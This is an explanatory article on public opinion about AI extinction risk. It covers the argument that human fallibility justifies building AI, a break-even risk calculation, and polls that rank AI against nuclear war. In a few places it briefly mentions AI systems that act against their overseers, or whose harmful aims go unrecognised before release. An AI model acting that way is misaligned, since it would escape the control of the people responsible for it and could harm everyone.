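# Public attitudes to AI risk and the argument that human fallibility justifies building advanced AI

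## The argument that human failings justify building advanced AI

The argument from human fallibility holds that human error, conflict and self-destruction give a reason to build advanced AI despite its risks. Someone who hears a warning about AI may point to humanity's mistakes, wars and thousands of nuclear weapons, and ask whether a machine would do worse. Advanced AI here means systems more capable than today's, up to superintelligence, which would outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The risks include misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. The most serious risks are existential, meaning they could lead to human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

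The claim that human failings justify building advanced AI combines two arguments. The error-rate argument is that machines should take over decisions because they would make fewer or smaller mistakes than people. The survival argument is that humanity is likely to destroy itself without advanced AI, so the risk of building it is worth taking.

Researchers can check the error-rate version of the argument task by task, and people can accept it without having a view about extinction. But a machine that makes fewer errors than people can still do more harm. Suppose people make 100 errors a year at some job and each error kills one person, while a machine makes ten errors that each kill twenty. The machine would cause twice as many deaths. Copies of one program also share its faults and can fail in many places at once, whereas human mistakes are usually more scattered. And a good average over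 ordinary cases is weak evidence about how a machine will handle rare, untested cases, which matter most in a war.

The survival version of the argument can hold even if AI is unreliable, as long as going without AI is more dangerous. The case for this rests on how risk accumulates over time. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that even a very low yearly likelihood of nuclear war, if it never declines, adds up to near certainty of catastrophe over enough years. On this view, a world without AI also carries risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the same point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he denies that there is any "risk-free baseline" to return to.

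A person can accept one version of the argument and reject the other. Someone might want software to read X-rays but think nuclear war is far too unlikely to justify the risk of building superintelligence. Someone else might not trust a machine with any important decision but believe that humanity won't survive long on its own.

### Two claims that people confuse with it

A related claim is that AI deserves less attention because other threats are larger. This is a view about priorities and gives no reason to build AI. Even if nuclear war were ten times more likely than an AI catastrophe, building AI would only add a second danger if it left the risk of nuclear war unchanged.

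The other claim also starts from human fallibility but draws the opposite conclusion, that fallible people will misuse AI or build it badly. Critch and Krueger (2020) present both arguments in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They argue that humanity should not expect to avoid extinction by default, and quote a list of human failings in support: people handle very large and very small numbers poorly, and policymakers seldom plan far beyond the current administration. The dangers they describe include unsafe races to develop AI and systems whose bad aims nobody recognises before release. But they also think safe and powerful AI could help to avert other catastrophes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also covers misuse, competitive races and accidents inside organisations, which are all familiar human failings.

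So anyone who says that governments are too careless to be trusted with nuclear weapons needs to explain why the same governments, or companies they supervise, would build superintelligence carefully. A decent reply is that people have to manage nuclear weapons well every year for as long as the weapons exist, but might have to get the arrival of superintelligence right only once. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) sets out the distinction behind this reply, which comes from Bostrom. State risks, such as nuclear war or asteroid strikes, accumulate for as long as the world stays vulnerable, while step risks are concentrated around a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A careless species might survive one dangerous step but not centuries of exposure to a state risk. However, its chance of surviving the step depends on how large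 the step risk is, which the reply doesn't establish.

### The break-even risk

Simple algebra gives the highest spike in risk at which building AI would still make sense. Let q be the background risk (the chance of catastrophe from causes other than AI over a stated period) if nobody builds AI. Let r be the background risk over the same period if people build AI and it goes well. Let p be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

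Without AI, the chance of getting through the period is 1 − q. With AI, humanity has to survive the AI and then survive whatever background risk remains, so the chance is (1 − p)(1 − r). Building improves the odds only if

(1 − p)(1 − r) > 1 − q,

which rearranges to

p < (q − r)/(1 − r).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the highest chance of AI catastrophe at which building AI still leaves people no worse off by the chosen measure, here survival. It can never be larger than q. It would equal q if AI removed the background risk entirely (r = 0), and zero if AI removed none of it.

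This table covers a 50-year period and is based on the assumption that AI, if it goes well, cuts the yearly background risk by three-quarters. The inputs are illustrative.

| Yearly background risk without AI | q over 50 years | r over 50 years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 22% | about 6% | about 17% |
| 0.1% | about 4.9% | about 1.2% | about 3.7% |
| 0.02% | about 1% | about 0.25% | about 0.75% |

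The result is almost proportional to the value in the first column, and nobody knows what that value should be. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer, looked for studies of how often nuclear deterrence might fail and found none. His own preliminary analysis covered only one way for deterrence to fail. It put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 0.02% to 0.5% a year, a range that covers every row of the table. In *Can humanity achieve century nuclear peace*, 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts) estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Spread evenly over the roughly 21 years from 2024, those estimates come to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

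Even people who lived through the same event disagree about how risky it was. Scouras recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in a hundred. Scouras concludes that such estimates rest on intuition or very simple analysis. Small differences in yearly risk are also easy to dismiss, because people tend to treat a yearly risk as a one-off. A course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, corrects this by showing that a 0.1% yearly chance adds up to roughly 1% over ten years and 10% over a hundred.

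Someone who counts wealth or length of life, rather than survival alone, will also get a different break-even risk from the same p, q and r. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, compares total welfare with and without transformative AI, and examines how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for much faster economic growth.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares building now with never building, and most people who oppose rapid development want neither. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends slow and careful development until existential risk is negligible, and offers under 0.001% per century as an example. That is thousands of times stricter than even the 3.7% in the table. Most of the gap arises because the two sides compare building now with different alternatives. If the benefits will still be there after a delay, accepting a large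 risk to have them sooner looks foolish. Some enthusiasts complain that humanity loses a galaxy with every year of delay, and the paper replies that humanity could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct. The galaxy comparison leaves out the damage a war might do during the delay.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have about a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and that each year of research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) would lower that chance by about one percentage point. He estimates that existential risk from nature, nuclear war, climate change and other standing dangers increases by 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. He acknowledges that the one-point figure is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on it. In the most dangerous row of the table, p is 17%, right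 at the break-even risk. Waiting a year means spending that year at a background risk of 0.5% instead of 0.125%, and safety research makes up for the difference if it lowers p by about 0.3 of a percentage point. Postponing AI can therefore be worthwhile even when AI passes the break-even test.

The quarter in the worked example is also an assumption, and AI could instead raise the background risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) treats the possible use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as something that could change strategic stability. If r ended up higher than q, the break-even risk would be negative and no AI would be safe enough to justify building on these grounds. A race to build superintelligence might also start a war before anyone finished building it, and neither q nor r includes that risk. McAleese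 also worries about the reverse effect, since war or worsening relations between great powers could make careless AI development more likely.

The strongest objection to the nuclear form of the survival version is that a terrible war is different from extinction. The formula makes sense only if "catastrophe" means the same thing in p, q and r. Scouras accepts that nuclear war could kill billions and set civilisation back centuries, but he denies that it is an existential risk, because he sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth. Forecasters also distinguish between the two outcomes, but they do not rule out extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists gave a median 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.55% chance that they would bring the population below 5,000. For superforecasters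 the figures were 4% and 0.074%.

The break-even risk cannot exceed q, so by the specialists' estimate it is at most 0.55%. If extinction is the outcome to avoid, even an AI that immediately eliminated nuclear danger would not justify a 1% chance of extinction. Someone who cares mainly about mass death can use the 8% figure instead, but must then include in p every AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which raises p.

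The survival version of the argument is stronger when it relies on technologies that do not exist yet. McAleese takes his figures for this century from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. The last three combine to about 8%, compared with Ord's 10% for AI. These numbers give some support to building superintelligence first, so that it can help humanity manage the other dangers. McAleese objects that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which may cancel the gain. He prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, though he admits that this would take a great deal of coordination. The estimates for AI and for the other dangers are too close and too uncertain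 to settle the matter.

### What surveys can show

Surveys can show whether ordinary people reason in any of these ways, but the form of a question affects the answers. An open question lets respondents answer in their own words, while a closed question gives them a list of options. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a test after the 2008 American presidential election, in which pollsters asked what issue had mattered most to people's vote. When the list included the economy, 58% chose it; when there was no list, 35% named it. More people will likewise name AI when it is on a list than when the question is open, because a list leads them to compare the options given rather than answer with what is already on their mind.

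The wording of a poll question can change answers as much as events do. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 43%. Question order also matters. A question about nuclear war just before one about AI can prompt respondents to compare the two when they might not have otherwise. And when a poll asks people whether they agree or disagree with a statement, some, more often the less educated, tend to agree regardless of what it says.

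Poll results also depend on who answers. Pollsters using random samples select people to invite by chance, while opt-in online panels consist of people who signed up, some of whom answer carelessly or dishonestly. In a February 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked an opt-in sample whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of adults under 30 said they did, though the true share rounds to zero. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes an opt-in poll that appeared to show widespread Holocaust denial among young Americans, before a random sample found very little. Such errors are hard to correct: Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods, and one of them, matching respondents to voter files, increased the error because it removed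 genuine respondents. If an opt-in poll finds that a tenth of young adults hold a startling opinion about AI, many of them may not actually hold it.

Even a careful poll about worry does not show what people want done about AI. A respondent may be very worried about AI and still want it built, because nuclear war worries her more or because she expects a rival country to build it regardless. Another may want AI stopped to protect his job, without ever thinking about extinction. To test the survival version of the argument directly, a pollster would have to describe the danger of building AI, the danger of going without it and the option of waiting, then ask respondents to choose. Surveys seldom do this, so most of the evidence is indirect. A ranking of threats gives some evidence of how people compare the danger of building AI with the danger of going without it, but does not show whether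 they expect AI to reduce the other threats.

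## How people rank AI among threats to human survival

In polls about what might wipe out humanity, nuclear war usually ranks at or near the top and AI well below it. But the share of people who cite AI varies widely. In April 2023 it was 44% in one American poll and 4% in another, and much of that gap comes from how the pollsters asked the question.

The 44% comes from a poll by YouGov, which draws its respondents from an opt-in panel. It asked 1,000 American adult citizens to rate, one at a time, how likely nine possible causes were to end the human race. Nuclear weapons came first, with 70% calling them at least somewhat likely to do so, followed by a world war (67%), an act of God (62%), a pandemic (56%), climate change (53%) and an asteroid (50%). AI came seventh, ahead of a global inability to have children (36%) and an alien invasion (25%). The figures for pandemics, climate change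 and asteroids come from a radio station's summary of the poll, 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023).

YouGov also asked how concerned people were about each cause, and AI rose to fifth. Some 46% were at least somewhat concerned that it would end the human race, against 66% for both nuclear weapons and world war, 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. AI overtook an act of God, which fell to 42%, and an asteroid, which fell to 37%, perhaps because people worry less about dangers that nobody can prevent. AI was the only one of the nine causes that more people were concerned about than considered likely, although the two-point difference is within the margin of error.

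The share of respondents concerned about extinction by AI was 46% in two YouGov polls, even though the surrounding questions changed. The earlier poll, of 20,810 adults, raised the subject after a question that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people. The second poll dropped that introduction, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible (10% did) and asked about eight other threats as well as AI.

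However, rating threats separately tends to make each one look large. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about human extinction in general. Only 43% were at least somewhat concerned, a smaller share than for nuclear weapons alone, even though anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction in general. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more likely than the broader event that includes it. Naming a threat makes it easier to picture, which probably raised AI's score along with the others.

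### Choosing from a list

AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between threats. Also in April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42% of the population would choose nuclear war. Climate change came second, a pandemic got 8%, and AI came last of the five named threats, with 4%.

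While 4% of the sample chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, 22% said in answer to another question that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% said the same about the next ten years. So most of the people who considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely chose something else as the most likely cause.

YouGov regularly asks people to select up to three causes from a list that "are the most likely to cause human extinction". In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 American adult citizens from mid-August, 55% selected nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% robots or AI. *The Rapture* (2025), a YouGov poll of 1,101 people six weeks later, repeated the question but dealt mostly with religious beliefs about the end of the world. In that poll, 51% selected nuclear war, 35%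 climate change, 26% a pandemic, 25% an asteroid, 14% a religious apocalypse and 12% AI. The fall from 16% to 12% for AI is at the edge of what chance would produce, and the poll's ten questions about God and the end times may also have put people in mind of other answers.

The limit of three answers probably doesn't explain AI's low score. The August percentages add up to 208%, so people who named any cause chose about 2.3 on average, and many of those who left AI out could have added it without dropping another answer.

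Political views also affect AI's score, partly because of differences over climate change. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans selected climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans selected AI. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2023, when 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans chose AI, and suggested that some Republicans who rejected climate change had chosen AI instead. The gaps are small, but a higher score for AI doesn't necessarily mean greater alarm about it, because some respondents may have chosen it only after ruling out another answer.

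### Answers without a list

For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024. The question was open, so AI was counted only if people thought of it themselves. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They estimate that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI.

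The order of the top threats depends on how the researchers group the answers. Many people simply wrote "war", which had its own category. If war and weapons of mass destruction count as one threat, 75% of people name it, and it overtakes climate change even when climate change is combined with pollution and other environmental damage (65%). AI is not near the top under any such grouping.

British answers to the open question differ from those YouGov got with its list in 2023, when 55% selected nuclear war, 38% climate change and 17% AI. A larger share named climate change without the list, which is unsurprising because nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while most people in YouGov's gave about two. But the share choosing AI was almost twice as high with the list. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of extinction by AI until they see it written down, or may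 think of it but not mention it because it sounds silly.

There is a little evidence for the second explanation. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities also asked Americans to guess what percentage of other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. If people judge others partly by their own private opinions, some respondents were understating their fears. But they may also have overestimated how frightened others were, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

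The longest series of answers to an open-ended survey question comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of AI's dangers. In each round, it asks about 300 American adults to list, from most to least probable, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents count as aware of the risk if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they mention only "technology". The share who were aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest round, from the summer or early autumn of 2026.

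Both write-ups describe the method as rough, and their author doubts that the 24% or the 34% means much on its own. Some participants do not take the questions seriously, and some contradict themselves. He has more confidence in the rise. With 300 people in each round, chance alone could easily explain the increase from 12% to 15%, but probably not the last two increases, of nine and ten points. He suspects that the most recent increase came from faster progress in AI and what he calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, which drew heavy media coverage.

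Readers of the December figures raised two further problems. The Observatory records people as unaware of the risk from AI if they think three other dangers are more likely, even if they know all about it. The rankings also don't show how likely people think each danger is. One person might give her third choice a 20% chance of happening, while another might give his one in a million. The author accepted both points but doubted that they made much difference. The second matters a good deal when measuring how dangerous people think AI is, because someone who ranks AI third may still consider the danger remote and not fear it.

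The Observatory's figures are also higher than other surveys would suggest. People ought to be more likely to choose AI from a list than to name it unprompted, yet in 2025 only 12% to 16% of Americans chose it from YouGov's list, while 24% of the Observatory's participants named it without one. This is probably because the samples differ. YouGov weights its sample to match the adult population, and people who answer online studies for money may see more of AI than most. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction from AI, against 37% of those who never used them. Concern about nuclear weapons was almost the same in both groups, at 70% and 69%. So the Observatory's series is better evidence that awareness is growing than that a third of Americans now put AI among the top three threats.

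### Why the answers differ so much

The table compares the surveys that covered both AI and other threats. The last column shows the score for nuclear war or nuclear weapons divided by the score for AI.

| Survey | What people did | Nuclear | Climate change | Pandemic | AI | Nuclear ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated each cause | 70% | 53% | 56% | 44% | 1.6 |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Chose one cause | 42% | second place | 8% | 4% | 10.5 |
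| Elsey and Moss, Britain, summer 2024 | Named three causes unaided | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% | 4.7 |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Chose up to three causes | 55% | 34% | 26% | 16% | 3.4 |
| YouGov, US, September 2025 | Chose up to three causes | 51% | 35% | 26% | 12% | 4.3 |

People with consistent views can produce these results. Suppose everyone in a country believes that, over the next century, nuclear war has a 20% chance of ending humanity, climate change 10%, a pandemic 8% and AI 5%. Asked for the most likely cause of extinction, they would all name nuclear war. Asked for the three most likely causes, none would include AI. But if they rated each threat separately and considered a 5% chance "somewhat likely", 100% would call AI a somewhat likely cause of extinction.

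A question that asks for one cause shows what people think is most dangerous, but not what they would rank second or lower. Rating each threat separately shows how many people consider it credible, but that is a low threshold. In 2023, a quarter of Americans considered an alien invasion credible, whereas only 2% selected aliens from YouGov's list in 2025. When people name threats without a list, their answers depend on memory and recent news as well as judgement.

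The period a question covers also affects the answers. YouGov's 2023 ratings had no time limit, so a respondent could call AI likely to end humanity even if they expected this to happen thousands of years from now. Having no limit raises the ratings for asteroids even more, because almost any rare natural disaster becomes likely over a long enough period. The 100-year limit in the British and Observatory surveys should favour dangers that people expect soon.

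None of these questions measures how much people worry from day to day. When Rethink Priorities asked about that in April 2023, 72% said they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. Many of the 46% who told YouGov that month that they were concerned about extinction must rarely have thought about it.

### Putting a number on the risk

A percentage should be more informative than a ranking, because it shows how large someone thinks a risk is. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say exactly zero. The mean was 26%, which overstates the risk that the typical American expected.

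One set of answers can give all these results. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 83%. The mean is 26%, the median is 15% and the most common answer is 1%. The two highest answers make up more than half of the total, and without them the mean drops below 15%. Rethink Priorities warns against summarizing such lopsided answers with an average and recommends showing the whole distribution.

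The survival version of the argument from human fallibility can seem to hold or fail depending on whether a writer uses the mean or the median of the public's risk estimates. Suppose that humanity has a 20% chance of extinction from other causes this century and that AI, if it goes well, would cut this to 5%. The break-even risk from AI is then (0.20 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 16%. Someone who took the mean of 26% as the public's view would conclude that ordinary people should oppose building AI on these grounds, while someone who took the median of 15% would conclude the opposite. Neither figure represents a single public view, because people who say 1% and people who say 60% disagree about whether the danger is serious at all.

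Respondents also probably do not mean these percentages literally. In the same poll, 59% agreed with the statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That level of agreement is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk. Rethink Priorities cautions that respondents may not understand what different probabilities imply, and that the wording and answer options could easily change their answers.

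Mandel (2023), in the preprint *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, cites a survey in which 912 college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. Mandel takes this as a sign that the public agrees with experts that AI is the greatest danger to humanity, but it only shows that the graduates agreed with experts about the size of the risk from AI. Showing that they also ranked AI first would require their estimates for nuclear war and the other threats. Experts do rank AI first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI, more than five times what nuclear specialists gave for extinction from nuclear weapons. Superforecasters gave 0.38% for AI, also about five times their figure for nuclear weapons. But when pollsters have asked the public to compare threats,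 AI has come well behind nuclear war.

### How rankings follow the news

The order of threats can change within weeks. In January 2022, YouGov (2022) put its list to 1,747 British adults, and nuclear war (43%) and climate change (42%) were nearly level. When YouGov asked again after Russia invaded Ukraine, nuclear war had risen to 61%, while climate change was at 41% and the other causes had barely changed. By 2023, nuclear war had fallen to 55%.

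The 2023 and 2024 figures for AI should therefore be treated as historical. They predate most of the rise in the Observatory's series, and they predate Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of Americans said in September 2026 that they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. That 73% isn't a ranking, and it may be partly due to the separate-rating effect that raised the figures for every threat in 2023. The most recent rankings of extinction causes by the public that include AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics appear to be YouGov's two from 2025.

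Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* on a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. But the survey covered general concerns, so someone who chose AI might have been thinking about their job rather than human survival.

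The United Nations' Global Risk Report compares a wider range of dangers, 28 in all. It surveyed about 1,300 people from government, business, universities, civil society and international organisations between February and April, so it does not measure public opinion. They ranked failure to address climate change as the most important risk, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). Large-scale war had climbed 16 places since 2024 in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to occur. AI stood out mainly among respondents in East and Southeast Asia.

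### Does fear of nuclear war favour building AI?

Fear of nuclear war supports the survival version of the argument only if people also expect AI to make such a war less likely, and none of these rankings measures whether they do.

Someone might put the chance of extinction at 10% from nuclear war and 4% from AI, ignoring all other threats. If she thinks AI would halve the nuclear risk to 5%, her break-even risk for AI is about 5.3%, so building it improves the odds of survival. If she thinks AI would only reduce the nuclear risk to 8%, her break-even risk is about 2.2%, so building it makes the odds worse. She ranks nuclear war as the greater threat in both cases.

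A person who ranks AI first could still accept the argument for building it. He might give AI a 10% chance of causing extinction, nuclear war 8%, a pandemic 7% and climate change 5%. The last three combine to about 19%. If he expects a successful AI to cut that to 5%, building it improves the odds of survival as long as AI's own risk is below about 14%. His estimate is 10%, so he has a reason to build it.

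In YouGov's August 2025 poll, only 14% of Americans said AI had had a positive effect on international peace and security, while 36% said its effect had been negative, 28% saw no real effect and 23% did not know. The same respondents put nuclear war far ahead of every other threat. The question was about AI's effect so far, so some of them might still hope that a much more capable system would keep the peace, but few seem to think AI has begun to do so. They viewed AI's effect on healthcare and medicine more favorably, with 43% calling it positive and 23% negative. If the survival version of the argument appeals to the public at all, it may do so more easily as a hope of stopping the next pandemic than of preventing war.

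Many people must have thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to end humanity and still wanted AI research paused. In April 2023, when ten times as many Americans chose nuclear war as chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, Rethink Priorities found that 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. Opposition was strongest among those who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm. That question covered all of AI's effects, so they could have been thinking of medicine or convenience as easily as survival.

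## What people say when asked to compare AI with nuclear war

The best-known comparison of AI with nuclear war is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published in May 2023. It calls on the world to make reducing the danger of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

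Most people agree with the CAIS statement when pollsters show it to them. Rethink Priorities found in June 2023 that 59% of American adults agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked about support instead of agreement, the answers were similar, with 58% in support, 22% opposed and 18% neutral. In July 2023, 70% of the 1,001 American voters YouGov polled agreed with the same sentence, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. The institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for caution about AI, but it kept the CAIS wording for this question. Its higher figure may come partly from polling voters, because Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, who are less likely than older adults to be registered to vote. Agreement in Australia was higher still, at 80% in early 2024, as Noetel, Saeri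 and Graham (2024) report in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*.

These figures are hard to interpret because the statement combines several claims. Someone who agrees with all of it believes that AI might cause extinction, that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and that the risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who disagrees may reject only one of these. "Alongside" is also vague. Some readers may take it to mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war, and others that AI only belongs on the same list. Two people who think nuclear war is ten times as dangerous as AI could therefore give opposite answers.

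Agreeing with a survey statement also commits a respondent to nothing. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, and only about 2% thought it likely and did list AI. The other 4% or so who listed AI did not expect it to end humanity, and may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

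In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) call the CAIS statement the most successful attempt so far to draw public attention to the risk of extinction. But they see little strong evidence that it made people more interested in regulating AI, and web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. When they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

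One explanation from Trippenbach and colleagues is that people respond more readily to dangers they can connect with their own experience. *The Day After*, a 1983 film, changed public opinion on nuclear weapons when schoolchildren knew the pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe on that scale, which may be part of the reason AI comes so far behind nuclear war when people rank threats. However, Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and tested which messages might do that, so people may have believed a message that failed to move them.

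### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans through Prolific for a follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, excluding anyone who had taken part in its earlier AI surveys. Participants said whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and briefly explained why in their own words. Rethink Priorities reported that 342 people (31.2%) disagreed.

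The researchers sorted only those 342 explanations by theme. One researcher assigned the themes, and another reviewed his work and assigned them again. An explanation could count towards several themes. The researchers considered only what people had explicitly written, so a comment like "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI would cause extinction.

The last column of the table converts the results into shares of all 1,101 participants.

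| Theme | What people wrote | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | Climate change, war, pandemics or other problems matter more | 36% | about 11% |
| Not extinction | AI will not wipe out humanity | 23.4% | about 7.3% |
| Not yet | AI is not a threat at present | 21.6% | about 6.7% |
| Control | People will program, regulate or switch off AI | 8.8% | about 2.7% |
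| Benefits | AI will do good | 8.8% | about 2.7% |
| Not capable | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm | 5.0% | about 1.5% |
| Science fiction | The fear comes from films | 2.9% | about 0.9% |

Rethink Priorities did not weight the answers, and half of the people who disagreed were 30 or younger, so the results are not estimates for the American population.

Many of those who wrote about other priorities objected to the comparison rather than to concern about AI. "It's not nuclear war bad," one of them wrote. Another thought the risks were worth considering, but "not to that extreme". These people might well support measures to make AI safer, and some might have agreed with the CAIS statement without the mention of nuclear war. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other great threats might provoke a backlash for this reason, although it can't tell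 from its data whether the comparison makes anyone less worried about AI itself.

Climate change came up often, even though the CAIS statement doesn't mention it. One person expected it to wipe out humanity "way way sooner" than AI could. Another thought AI was taking money away from the effort to deal with other dangers, and wanted those resources to go to climate change and social movements instead. This is almost the reverse of the survival version of the argument from human fallibility.

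People below the median age were more likely to mention other priorities: 43.3% did, compared with 27.8% of the rest. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers found it while checking for several demographic differences, and they want a larger survey to confirm it.

"Other priorities" and "not yet" appeared together more often than any other pair of themes, in 7.9% of the explanations. That is about what chance would produce. One theme appeared in 36% of explanations and the other in 21.6%, so about 7.8% would contain both if the two were unrelated. The overlap is not evidence that people rank AI lower because they think it is a distant problem, though some did say that.

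Some participants disagreed because they thought AI was still too primitive. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. This "not yet" reason has probably weakened more than any other since 2023, because AI systems have improved enormously.

The people who expected humans to stay in control were relying on human competence. One called AI a human creation that should be "easy to program to act in responsible ways", and another asked why nobody could just shut off a dangerous computer. Anyone who believes this does not need the argument from human fallibility, because they expect people to build AI well and correct it when it goes wrong.

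### Where the premise of human failure leads

Three of the comments mention human failings or human survival, and they reach different conclusions. One participant called the risk of extinction overblown and said people were "in much more danger from governments" that use AI on their own populations. This person's concern about human wrongdoing leads to a fear of misuse. If governments are the problem, giving them more powerful AI makes it worse.

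A second participant wanted to embrace AI but admitted that humanity's record with technology was poor. In this person's view, social media had run amok because it was "left in the hands of humans". This resembles the start of the error-rate version of the argument, but the participant did not suggest handing decisions to machines. They thought people could control AI and use it for good if they learned from their mistakes. They also compared AI with nuclear weapons, as something powerful that needs to be kept under control.

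Only the third comment resembles the survival version. Its writer suggested that people might use AI to increase "our survivability", but also said that AI did not put humanity at risk of extinction. For someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe (p in the break-even formula) at zero, any reduction in other risks is a pure gain.

Rethink Priorities put both the social media comment and the survivability comment under benefits, a theme that covers about 30 people, or 2.7% of everyone surveyed. Of the eight comments it quotes on that theme, only the survivability comment mentions survival. The others are about daily life, healthcare, economic growth or a dislike of pessimism. Even if all 30 people had been thinking of survival, they would still have been a small share of those who disagreed.

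The view that humanity won't last without AI may be more common among those who agreed, since a person can hold it and still want the world to make the risk from AI a priority. Nobody coded the comments of people who agreed, although Rethink Priorities says many repeated that AI was risky. The question was also about priorities rather than whether to build AI, so people had little reason to bring up the case for building it. Some people may have disagreed on instinct and found an explanation afterwards, in which case answering their stated objection would not change their minds.

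### Street interviews and readers' letters

Remarks by individual members of the public show which arguments exist, but not how common they are, because reporters choose whom to interview and which answers to use, and editors choose which letters to print. The remarks do show more fully how someone gets from a belief about people to a belief about AI.

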